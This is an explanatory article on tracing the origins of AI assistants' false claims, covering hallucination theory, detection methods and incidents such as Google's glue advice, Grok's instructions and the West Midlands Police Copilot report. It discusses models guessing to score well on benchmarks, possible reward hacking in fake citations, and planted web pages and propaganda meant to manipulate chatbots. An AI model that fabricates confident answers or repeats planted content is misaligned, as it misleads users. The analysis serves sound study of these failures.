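If the training data is public, a failed search is some evidence that the claim had no source, although a source may use words that nobody searched for. If the data is private, the investigator has only indirect tests, which often miss a real source. Suppose a learned falsehood and an invention seem equally likely at first. If a test detects 80% of learned falsehoods and has no false positives, a negative result raises the probability of invention from 50% to 83%. If it detects only 10% of them, a negative result raises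 the probability to 53%.

Neither closed-book reruns nor ReDeEP's scores can distinguish a date the model learned in training from one it made up. To show that the model made up the date, the investigator needs positive evidence, such as answers that change from run to run or internal signs that the model didn't recognise the bridge.

### Why models invent facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would lead models to state falsehoods even if the training text contained no errors. Their proof compares generating statements with classifying them as valid or false.

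The classification test is half valid statements from the training distribution and half false ones, chosen uniformly from E plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test if it labels a statement valid whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. The resulting bound is:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures *calibration* as the difference between how often the model's output falls above the threshold and how often training text does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could predict the training text better by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

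The factor of 2 comes from adding up two kinds of mistake:

- If the model labels a share f of the falsehoods valid, each has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than f of its output.
- If it labels a share m of the valid text false, calibration requires about m of its output to fall below the threshold. Valid statements can fill at most V/E of that, so falsehoods must fill the rest.

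Each kind of statement makes up half the test, so the classification error is (f + m)/2. False output is therefore at least f + m − V/E − δ.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't classify them correctly if it never saw them in training. To estimate how many such facts a model will face, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing that counts the facts seen exactly once. If a model's training data has ten statements about birthdays, with five about Einstein, three about a film star and one each about two local councillors, then two of the ten concern a person mentioned only once. The *singleton rate* is therefore 20%, and Turing's method estimates that about 20% of future statements from the same source will concern people who haven't appeared at all.

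A calibrated model that answers questions in those proportions should therefore be wrong about birthdays at least roughly 20% of the time. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without questions or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) restates it as an approximate equality between a calibrated model's hallucination rate and the probability of facts missing from its training data.

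The exact bound for N training statements is:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is 18.9% for a billion statements but only 7.7% for a million. For ten thousand, the bound is below zero, so it rules out no error rate. The ten statements above illustrate how to count singletons, but they are far too few for the theorem to give a useful bound.

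The bridge's opening year is like an obscure birthday. If few documents mention it, it's more plausible that the assistant invented the date, but the bound applies to a rate over many questions, so we can't use it to tell where one answer came from. The assistant might still have taken a wrong date from the only article on the subject.

The result also applies mainly to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucination by answering from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know", though it would not be calibrated in their sense. Some errors without a source also don't come from missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the question and contains one D.

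### Whether grading encourages guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. If ten opening years seem equally likely, a guess then earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

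They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right would then score, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so a guess about the bridge with a one-in-ten chance of being right averages −0.8, and the model scores higher by abstaining.

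The main weakness of this argument is that it shows which answers maximise a test score, but not that training for such scores caused deployed models to make things up. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that the 2025 paper names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but includes no experiment to separate their effects.

Naboulsi tried to show that claims had no source by asking 900 questions, initially of twelve versions of open models at different stages of training. Some had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had no correct source. Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in post-trained models but not in the original base models.

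These results fit the incentive argument, but Naboulsi had predicted before the experiment that the rise would be concentrated where fabrication was most tempting, and it was not. The models may only have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and a proper test would have to change the reward during training. For an investigator, the cause matters less than the fact that an assistant may give a definite year even when it has almost no basis for choosing one.

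### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

A model that is guessing may give different answers when asked again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

*Semantic entropy* measures this variation while ignoring differences in wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The investigator samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other. "It opened in 1931" and "The opening year was 1931" would go together. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is:

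H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If four give 1931, three give 1929, two give 1933 and one gives 1928, the four terms are about 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23. H is their sum, about 1.28 *nats*, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten different answers would give the maximum, about 2.30.

Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy that treated every wording as a separate answer. The method is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish these from errors that a model repeats because it learned them from false training text.

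High entropy therefore suggests guessing but doesn't prove it. If some websites list the bridge's opening year as 1931 and others as 1929, the model may have learned both dates and alternate between them. Answers spread evenly over a dozen nearby years are better evidence of guessing than answers split between two.

Low entropy is harder to interpret. A model with a 90% probability of answering 1931 has a 35% chance of giving that answer in all ten samples, so an entropy of 0 doesn't rule out some variation. More importantly, a stable answer could be a falsehood the model learned or a guess it repeats. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so if 1931 has a probability of 12% and every other year has less, the assistant will answer 1931 every time without a good basis for it. The investigator should therefore sample at a higher temperature, or read the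 token probabilities if they are available.

Post-training may also make guesses look more certain. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterward. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blames training that penalises "I don't know" as much as an error.

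Asking other companies' models can provide another clue. When Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants about Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and year, which looks like guessing. If several unrelated models all gave 1931 as the year the bridge opened, a shared source on the web would be more likely. But the models might also have trained on one another's output, or independently generated the same plausible year.

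### Signals that a model recognises a name

A developer can look for evidence of guessing inside the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found some features that were active for names the model recognised and others that were active for names it didn't.

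When the researchers strengthened the features that signal a known name, the model made up facts about unfamiliar people and things that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Strengthening the features that signal an unknown name made it decline questions it could answer.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some features make the model decline to answer by default, and features for known names suppress them. The model therefore names Michael Jordan's sport but declines to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model answered fairly consistently that Batkin played chess. That claim had no source, but its consistency across repeated samples could have made it look like something the model had learned.

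The mechanism can also fail without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, even though the model apparently couldn't recall a suitable paper.

In the bridge case, strongly active features for an unfamiliar name would be positive evidence that the model invented the date. Features for a familiar name would be much less informative, because they should be active both if the model learned 1931 from a bad article and if it knew only the bridge's name and guessed the year. The experiments used selected prompts on models that have since been replaced, and they did not establish how often such a signal correctly identifies an invented claim.

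Training text can also shape an invented answer without ever stating it. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) tracked which words were closest to a model's internal state at each layer. In one prompt, "river" showed that "bank" meant a riverbank, but the state of a 0.6-billion-parameter model shifted from river-related words to financial ones across the layers, and the model gave the financial answer. The researchers attribute such shifts to words that often occur together in training. They studied misread prompts in models with up to about a billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of this applies to invented dates in large assistants.

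### Ignorance and error despite knowledge

An investigator can also test whether the model knows the correct year, 1934. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each question six times without supplying any documents. They generated five answers by random sampling and one by choosing the most probable token at each step. They classified a model as knowing the answer if all six answers were right and as ignorant of it if all six were wrong, and they excluded questions with mixed results.

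The researchers then changed the prompts for the questions that the models could answer correctly. Some prompts contained only a request for accurate answers, while others included typing errors or earlier false answers. The models got 4–24% of these questions wrong. Even a request to be "entirely factual and precise", with one worked example, led Llama-3.1-8B to change its correct answer for Greenland's national animal, the polar bear, to the Arctic fox.

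Adding an instruction to be accurate "regardless of any issues in the text" fixed 9–51% of the errors made when the model had the relevant knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but only 0.8–3.2% of those caused by missing knowledge. A classifier that used the models' internal activity to distinguish the two kinds of error and correct answers was right 50–70% of the time (33% by chance), too rarely to settle the cause of a single error.

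Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, added the model's certainty in its answer as a second dimension:

| | High certainty in 1931 | Low certainty in 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows 1934 | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model does not know 1934 | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

"Uninformed guess" is a misleading label when the goal is to trace a claim to its source. As the paper acknowledges, a model can be certain of a wrong answer because it memorised a falsehood or because it made up something plausible. The test for knowledge checks only whether the model can produce the right answer, so it doesn't distinguish between these causes. A model that doesn't know the right answer is 1934 may still have learned 1931 from a newspaper. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), a related study of errors that models make with certainty despite knowing the right answer, leaves to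 future work the cases where the model is certain of an incorrect answer.

Whether a model "knows" something also depends on how researchers measure it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions each. When the final layer favored another token, they looked for the first token of the correct answer in the middle layers. Using the logit lens, they found it in 23–42% of these failures. They counted the token as found only if it scored higher than up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

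Two other decoding methods found the token in 33–43% and 27–31% of failures, but all three methods agreed on only 10–16%. A control trained on random labels flagged 10–15%. An investigator who used just one method could therefore conclude that the model had encoded 1934 when another method would suggest that it hadn't.

Ruscio and Thompson also found a possible reason for stable errors. In 67–82% of failures, the model's average preference across questions favored the wrong token over the right one, and these preferences were linked to how common each token was. A model might keep answering 1931 partly because it tends to favor that token. This tendency was only part of the explanation, since removing the frequency-related signal corrected only 2–5% of failures.

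For some questions, a model also answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. Copying its internal state from the successful run into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the network, recovered the correct first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. An investigator should therefore try several formats before concluding that the correct year isn't stored in the model.

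### Assistants that store notes about users

An assistant with long-term memory can store a false note in one conversation and repeat it months later. The later answer then has a source, but the model may have invented the note's contents. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to find the stage at which such an error began. The researchers sampled 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems gave on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations.

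The researchers separated questions whose answers were in the conversation from those whose answers weren't, which the assistant should have declined to answer. GPT-5.2 then assigned each error to one of three stages and to a more specific category within that stage.

| Stage | Conversation contains the answer | Conversation does not contain the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a note | Fact never stored, stored in distorted form, or not updated | Note fabricated, or unjustified inference stored as fact |
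| Retrieving notes | Right note missed or ranked too low; notes too broad or too narrow, contradictory, or distracting | Related note mistaken for an answer, or weak evidence stretched |
| Composing the answer | Mistake about time, failure to combine facts, misread wording, or fact applied beyond its scope | General knowledge used in place of notes, failure to recognise missing information, or invented chain of reasoning |

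The method traced 63.8% of errors to retrieval when the conversation contained the answer, and 97.7% to the writing stage when it didn't. People who checked the detailed labels agreed with 93% of them.

The 97.7% figure is probably too high because of the order of the checks. For questions without an answer, GPT-5.2 first looked for any stored note, even a loosely related one, that could plausibly have led to the false answer. If it found one, the method attributed the error to the writing stage. GPT-5.2 checked the retrieved notes only if it had found nothing in storage. Because retrieved notes come from storage, few errors could be attributed to retrieval.

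For example, a user mentions that their grandfather crossed the bridge in 1931, and the assistant stores that remark. Later the user asks, "What year did I tell you the bridge opened?", although they never gave one. The assistant retrieves the note and answers 1931. The note is accurate, so the mistake happened when the assistant used it to answer a different question. The published procedure would still assign the error to the writing stage, because the note is in storage and plausibly led to the answer. Human checks of the detailed labels might not reveal this if the reviewers followed the same order.

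The investigator should instead compare the note with the original conversation. If the note contains the false claim that the bridge opened in 1931, the falsehood arose when the note was written. If the note is accurate, the investigator can remove it and rerun the question, as with a retrieved page, to test whether it contributed to the error.

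## Public incidents and what their investigators established

When an assistant's false claim reaches the news, the people who trace it are usually journalists, official inspectors or the company that runs the assistant. Journalists and inspectors often have little more than a screenshot and a few links. The company has the logs, but it also has an interest in which explanation the public accepts.

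### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States, someone searched for a way to stop cheese sliding off pizza. The AI summary suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce to make it tackier. Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* credits the news site 404 Media with tracing the advice to an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. The joke also recommended non-toxic glue, in the same quantity and for the same reason, and a match on all these details is unlikely to be a coincidence.

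Liz Reid, Google's head of search, gave the company's explanation in a blog post on 30 May 2024. She wrote that AI Overviews generally don't make things up as other language models might, because they rely on search results. She said their errors usually came from misreading questions or web pages, or from a shortage of good pages on a subject. She attributed the glue advice to a joke on a discussion forum.

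The model could have learned the joke in training, even though its answer matched a Reddit post. Google had agreed earlier that year to license Reddit posts, partly for training its models. The Freethink article uses the glue advice to illustrate the danger of training on flawed data. A closed-book rerun, with retrieval switched off, would have helped to show whether the advice came from training or retrieval, but outsiders couldn't do this in Google's product.

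Better evidence for retrieval came in June 2024. The journalist Katie Notopoulos had made a pizza with glue, eaten some of it and written about it for Business Insider. The Verge then reported that when someone asked Google how much glue to add to pizza, the AI Overview gave the same eighth of a cup and cited her article. The article was only weeks old, so the system had almost certainly found it by searching. The product had clearly turned a new web page into the same bad advice, though the first answer could still have had another origin.

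AI Overviews also advised people to eat at least one rock a day. Freethink attributes this to Reddit too, but Reid named as the source a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. Hardly anyone else had written about how many rocks to eat, so the search had little else to retrieve. Researchers call such a gap a *data void*. The two errors look alike and became famous in the same week, which may be why later accounts give them the same source.

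### A death from rabies

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, stated that Donald Trump had reportedly died of rabies on 7 June. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false story on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. According to one of the reports it collects, members of a Reddit group, which the database identifies as r/poisonai, invented the story and WKNA49 published it as real news. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". The company fixed the result and planned updates.

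The evidence for retrieval is strong. The WKNA49 page contained the claim. The supposed death was less than three weeks old, so the story probably did not exist when the developer trained the model. DuckDuckGo also says Search Assist generates its answers from the sources they cite, which leaves few other places the claim could have come from. Each answer links to only one or two sources, so an investigator has far fewer pages to check than with most chatbots.

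The database's account does not include a rerun without the WKNA49 page. If DuckDuckGo fixed the result by removing only that page, the fix was an ablation. But DuckDuckGo could instead have blocked the question or replaced the answer by hand, which would not show where the original answer came from. It is also unclear whether Search Assist read the original Reddit posts. If it did, removing the WKNA49 page alone might have made little difference.

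The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development lists the case in its database of AI incidents as *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary describes it as "data poisoning", and the entry also mentions hallucination. Data poisoning usually means planting text in a model's training data, though some people also use the term for planted web pages. Someone who took it in the usual sense might conclude that only retraining could fix the error, when removing one page from the search results might have been enough. "Hallucination" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either a claim copied from a false page or one the model made up.

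### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, although scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique. Retraction Watch reports that a Russian chemist pointed out the phrase online in November 2022 after seeing it in a scientific paper. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, then found several more papers that used it, most with authors from Iran.

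Magazinov speculated that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" began with a bad scan of a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them. He thought a language model might have learned the phrase from the scan and written it into text that fraudsters then copied. Readers of the Retraction Watch article suggested instead that a translator or translation program might have confused the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative", which differ by a single dot.

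Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) combine the two explanations in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. They found the column error in two papers from the 1950s and think the phrase appeared in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 because of mistranslation. To find out which language models had learned the phrase, they gave each model extracts from the 1950s papers and looked at how it continued them.

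OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently completed the extracts with the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable completions all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction. The researchers also found the error in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

The researchers then compared public information about the models' training data and named Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, as the "most likely vector". According to Freethink, they could do this only because OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had listed Common Crawl as a source. The table separates what the researchers observed or tested from what they inferred.

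| Part of the explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A scan joined words from two columns | The words are next to each other on the scanned page | Observed |
| Iranian papers used the phrase because of a mistranslation | The two Farsi words differ by one dot | Inferred |
| GPT-3 had learned the phrase | GPT-3 completed the extracts with it; GPT-2 and BERT did not | Tested |
| GPT-3 learned it from Common Crawl | Public descriptions of the training data | Inferred |
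| Later papers contain it because their authors used AI | The phrase became more common in the 2020s | Inferred |

The test gives good evidence that GPT-3 had learned the phrase in training. But the extracts came from bacteriology papers that also discuss "vegetative" cells, and that word might have made GPT-3 more likely to produce the phrase. A useful control would test GPT-3 on other places where the same scan joins unrelated words. If GPT-3 reproduced those joins too, it had probably memorised the scan. If it produced only "vegetative electron microscopy", it might instead have learned the phrase from the Iranian papers, two of which were published before GPT-3's release.

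The case for Common Crawl is weaker. GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it could have memorised a rare phrase that was in GPT-2's training data but that GPT-2 did not retain. GPT-3's training data also included two collections of books that OpenAI barely described. Common Crawl is a reasonable guess because it was by far the largest source. Searching it for the phrase would be a better test, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that it holds millions of gigabytes and that few researchers outside large companies can work at that scale. Even a match would not show that the page passed the filtering OpenAI applied before training.

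Freethink's article describes the Australian team as having "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory. The experiment shows that a model can produce the phrase, but not that the phrase in any particular paper came from one. The phrase in the 2017 and 2019 papers cannot have come from GPT-3, which did not exist yet, so the translation error is the better explanation for those papers.

### Grok's changed instructions

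On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Four days later, xAI posted an explanation on X, where it blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions, not the language model. For 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok too likely to repeat what users' posts said, including extremist ones.

xAI said it had used ablations and other experiments to find the instructions responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. The company removed the outdated code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

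This finding has an advantage over those in the pizza and rabies cases because xAI reported testing the suspected cause. The company had the instructions, the model and the posts, so it could remove one line of the instructions and rerun the same conversation. But its statement didn't say how often Grok produced such posts with and without each line, so outsiders had to take the result on trust.

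After Grok's failure in May 2025, xAI began publishing its system prompts. In early July, the published version gained a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on the day of the offensive posts. Outsiders suspected that this line had caused the posts, but xAI later blamed different lines. A published prompt may therefore not contain every instruction a model receives.

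The change in instructions explains why the behaviour began when it did, but it doesn't fully explain where any particular statement came from. An instruction to match a user's tone contains no claims about Jews or Hitler, so Grok's claims about them must have come from users' posts or from its training, or been made up.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, advised by West Midlands Police, recommended barring fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. In a report for a further meeting on 24 October, the force said that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs have never played each other. According to Gizmodo's *British Police Used Microsoft Copilot for Faulty Report*, West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day.

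The force's explanation changed over six weeks, as the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes.

| Date | What the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | The error came from "social media scraping", not an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | It came from a Google search, and the force did not use AI |
| 12 January 2026 | It came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can search the web |

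Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* adds that, according to the January account, an officer found nothing in football intelligence systems and then "basically Googled". Even that account would not have ruled out AI, because Google was already showing AI Overviews above many search results.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated the force's advice and reported to the home secretary in a letter dated 14 January, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). He drew on about 200 documents and 20 interviews. Guildford had told the inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told them "in clear terms" that the false match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

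This account identifies Copilot as the source of the error, but not which part of it failed. Copilot may have found a page that contained the error, misread an accurate page, reproduced something false from its training data, or made up the match. We can't tell which from the interviewee's phrase, because people use "hallucination" for all of these.

Some details of the false claim are partly true, which suggests a mix-up. West Ham had a European match on 9 November 2023, but the report placed it in the Europa Conference League, in which Maccabi was playing that season and West Ham was not. Olympiacos played both clubs that season, so a page about its results could have contained both names. Copilot might have combined them from such a page, but a model could make the same mistake from its training data alone. If the staff member asked for Maccabi's most recent match in Britain, the question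 may also have contributed by implying that there was one.

Microsoft told Gizmodo that it couldn't reproduce the error and had asked the police for more information. The failure to reproduce it is weak evidence about what happened, because the false answer may have been rare and the web had changed since October. By January 2026, newspapers had reported that the match never took place, so a new search could find the correction.

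According to the committee's report, published in February 2026, confidential evidence indicated that some of the force's key claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The committee concluded that nobody had told Guildford about the use of Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January, and it saw evidence that the use was unauthorised.

At least one other false claim in the same police report probably had a human origin. The report said 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police told the inspectors they had used 1,200. They also said they had mentioned 5,000 to the British force when describing a different match, in Paris. Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption". Even when AI supplied some of the errors in a document, others may have a different source.

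Poor records made the investigation harder. An officer threw away his handwritten notes of the meeting with the Dutch police after turning them into an email, and Cooke found no evidence that officers had made notes at the time for several key documents. Neither Cooke's letter nor the committee's account of the incident includes the question put to Copilot, its answer or the links it gave.

Later inquiries have focused on people and procedures. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026) examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The inspectorate's final report followed in September and called for a review of public safety arrangements at events, according to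 Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). A conduct investigation can decide whether someone should have checked Copilot's answer without establishing why Copilot gave it.

### Russian propaganda in training and search

The hardest public dispute concerns whole campaigns rather than single answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was publishing falsehoods to influence chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in a year. NewsGuard said the network was flooding both search results and web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. Its claim therefore covers both retrieval and training, which would need different remedies.

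NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers, some of which linked to the network's articles. A link is evidence that the assistant found the article by searching, though it could have attached the link to a claim it had already learned. The link is only weak evidence that the network had changed the model's weights.

In August 2025, Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues published a reply. They tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to the network's sites, and most of those warned that the claims were disputed or false. The researchers found little evidence that Russia had shaped the models' training. They argued that the references resulted from data voids, which are subjects that few reliable sites have covered.

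Differences in prompts and claims could explain some of the gap between the two rates. Some of NewsGuard's questions assumed the false claim was true, and others asked the chatbot to write in support of it. The experiments with presuppositions showed that such prompts make models more likely to repeat a falsehood. The choice of claims also matters, since an obscure claim is more likely to fall into a data void. Neither study compared answers with and without search, so the rates don't show whether the models learned the falsehoods in training.

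Later figures are just as hard to interpret. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of responses with false claims in NewsGuard's tests rose from 18% to 35% in a year. During that time, chatbots had added web search and stopped declining questions, and either change could have contributed to the rise. If, for example, they had refused 30% of the questions in the first year, the false-claim rate among the questions they answered would already have been 26%, so fewer refusals could account for almost half of the rise.

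According to Euronews (2025), a newspaper test found that Le Chat, the assistant made by the French company Mistral, repeated false claims about France and its president 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. Mistral attributed the problems both to assistants connected to web search and to those that were not.

*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of 11 AI tools on ten pro-China falsehoods. The tools repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% of the time in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to differences in the sources and systems that the tools rely on. Asking in Mandarin changes the search results, but it may also draw on different training text, so comparing languages does not show whether a false claim came from retrieval or training data.

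The date a false claim first appeared is more informative. If that date is after the model's training data ended, the model can't have learned the claim in training. An investigator can combine this check with a closed-book rerun, in which the model answers without retrieval.

| When the falsehood appeared | Search on | Search off |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's training data ended | Could come from search, training, the question or a guess | Could come from training, the question or a guess |
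| After the model's training data ended | Could come from search, the question or a guess | Could come from the question or a guess |

The table assumes that nothing else in the context, such as the system instructions, contains the falsehood. It also depends on the date the training data actually ends, which may differ from the date the assistant gives when asked.

NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says its audits test claims in the month they are spreading. Many of those claims are probably too new to be in the models' training data, so failures on them are poor evidence that propaganda has entered the weights. NewsGuard also notes that as corrections appear, models begin to cite them, which search explains much better than training does. The March 2025 test included older claims, some from 2022, and training remains a possible source of failures on those.

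*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test that NewsGuard ran with the American broadcaster NPR. They put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. They asked in one question why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled in June 2026, and every chatbot caught the falsehood. Overall, the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge false claims.

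That attack took place only about two months before the results appeared, so the models probably relied on search to answer correctly. The result suggests that propaganda on the web doesn't automatically end up in a model's answers, because the model can compare pages or question the user's assumptions. However, the comparison favours chatbots, because a search engine mainly lists pages, and the user's assumptions go unchallenged unless one of those pages disputes them.

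The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reports that several models gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims, both before and after it had published articles on them. If a data void caused the first errors, a correction should help to fill it. Errors that persist could mean that the search missed the correction, that the model retrieved it but did not use it, or that the falsehood had another origin.

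A before-and-after test needs a comparison group because other things change at the same time. Suppose an assistant repeats 40% of a set of claims before Full Fact corrects them and 25% afterwards. If the rate for similar claims that nobody corrected falls from 40% to 35% over the same period, the corrections account for about 10 of the 15 points. The investigator would also need to record which pages the assistant retrieved, to see whether they included the correction.

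Answers can also improve within a day, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests. Companies don't usually retrain a large model that quickly, so such a change is more likely to come from new search results, changed instructions or random variation.

Some commentators, including Anika Collier Navaroli, still describe training as the main danger. Her October 2026 column in the Columbia Journalism Review, *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, discusses a fake American think tank with Israeli funding whose website published more than half a million words in about a hundred "reports" in nine days. She warns that such material becomes part of a model's training data, where its sources disappear. That could happen, but the volume of text shows only that someone tried to influence chatbots. To show that the attempt worked through training, researchers would at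 least need to find the false claims in a model's answers with search switched off.

### Why some cases were easier to solve

The best-supported explanations involve falsehoods that few texts could have supplied. An eighth of a cup of glue, a presidential death from rabies and a meaningless scientific phrase are all unusual enough that finding one in a text is evidence that the assistant's claim came from that text. Finding a page with the claim would be weaker evidence if the claim were about an ordinary-sounding football match between two real clubs, or were propaganda that many sites may repeat.

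Timing also helped investigators identify sources. The glue article and the rabies story were probably too recent to have come from training data, and comparing older models with GPT-3 narrowed down when the nonsense phrase had entered the training data. In Grok's case, xAI knew when its code had changed and could test the instructions directly. The West Midlands investigators had a date for the police report, but no public record of what Copilot had read or written.

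These cases are a biased sample because absurd answers are more likely to become news and easier to trace. A wrong opening year for a local bridge, for example, would attract little attention, and a search for the year would find many unrelated pages.

Companies' explanations also tended to favor them. Google blamed jokes on the web, DuckDuckGo blamed people who had tricked its tool, and xAI blamed instructions instead of its model. Outsiders could check much of what Google and DuckDuckGo said by reading the pages involved, but they could not repeat xAI's experiments. For the West Ham claim, even a screenshot of Copilot's answer with its links would have let investigators start with the simplest test, which is to open the cited pages and look for any mention of the match.

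## Several causes at once and the confidence a finding deserves

Even an investigator with complete logs may be unable to trace a false claim to a single origin. Suppose a retrieved page wrongly gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, and the model also learned that date in training. The assistant answers 1931 with a probability of 0.05 if it has neither source, 0.80 with either alone and 0.85 with both.

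### When removing either source changes little

The usual legal test for a cause is the *but-for test*, under which something is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Removing the page lowers the probability of "1931" only from 0.85 to 0.80, and removing the memory would do the same. By this test, neither source is a cause, even though together they raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.85. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*.

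Pages A and B caused the same difficulty, but a deployer could remove both and see the probability fall. Changing the prompt cannot remove a date from a deployed model's parametric memory. The developer would have to retrain the model without the relevant text, which also introduces random differences between training runs, or use *machine unlearning*, which adjusts a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on that text.

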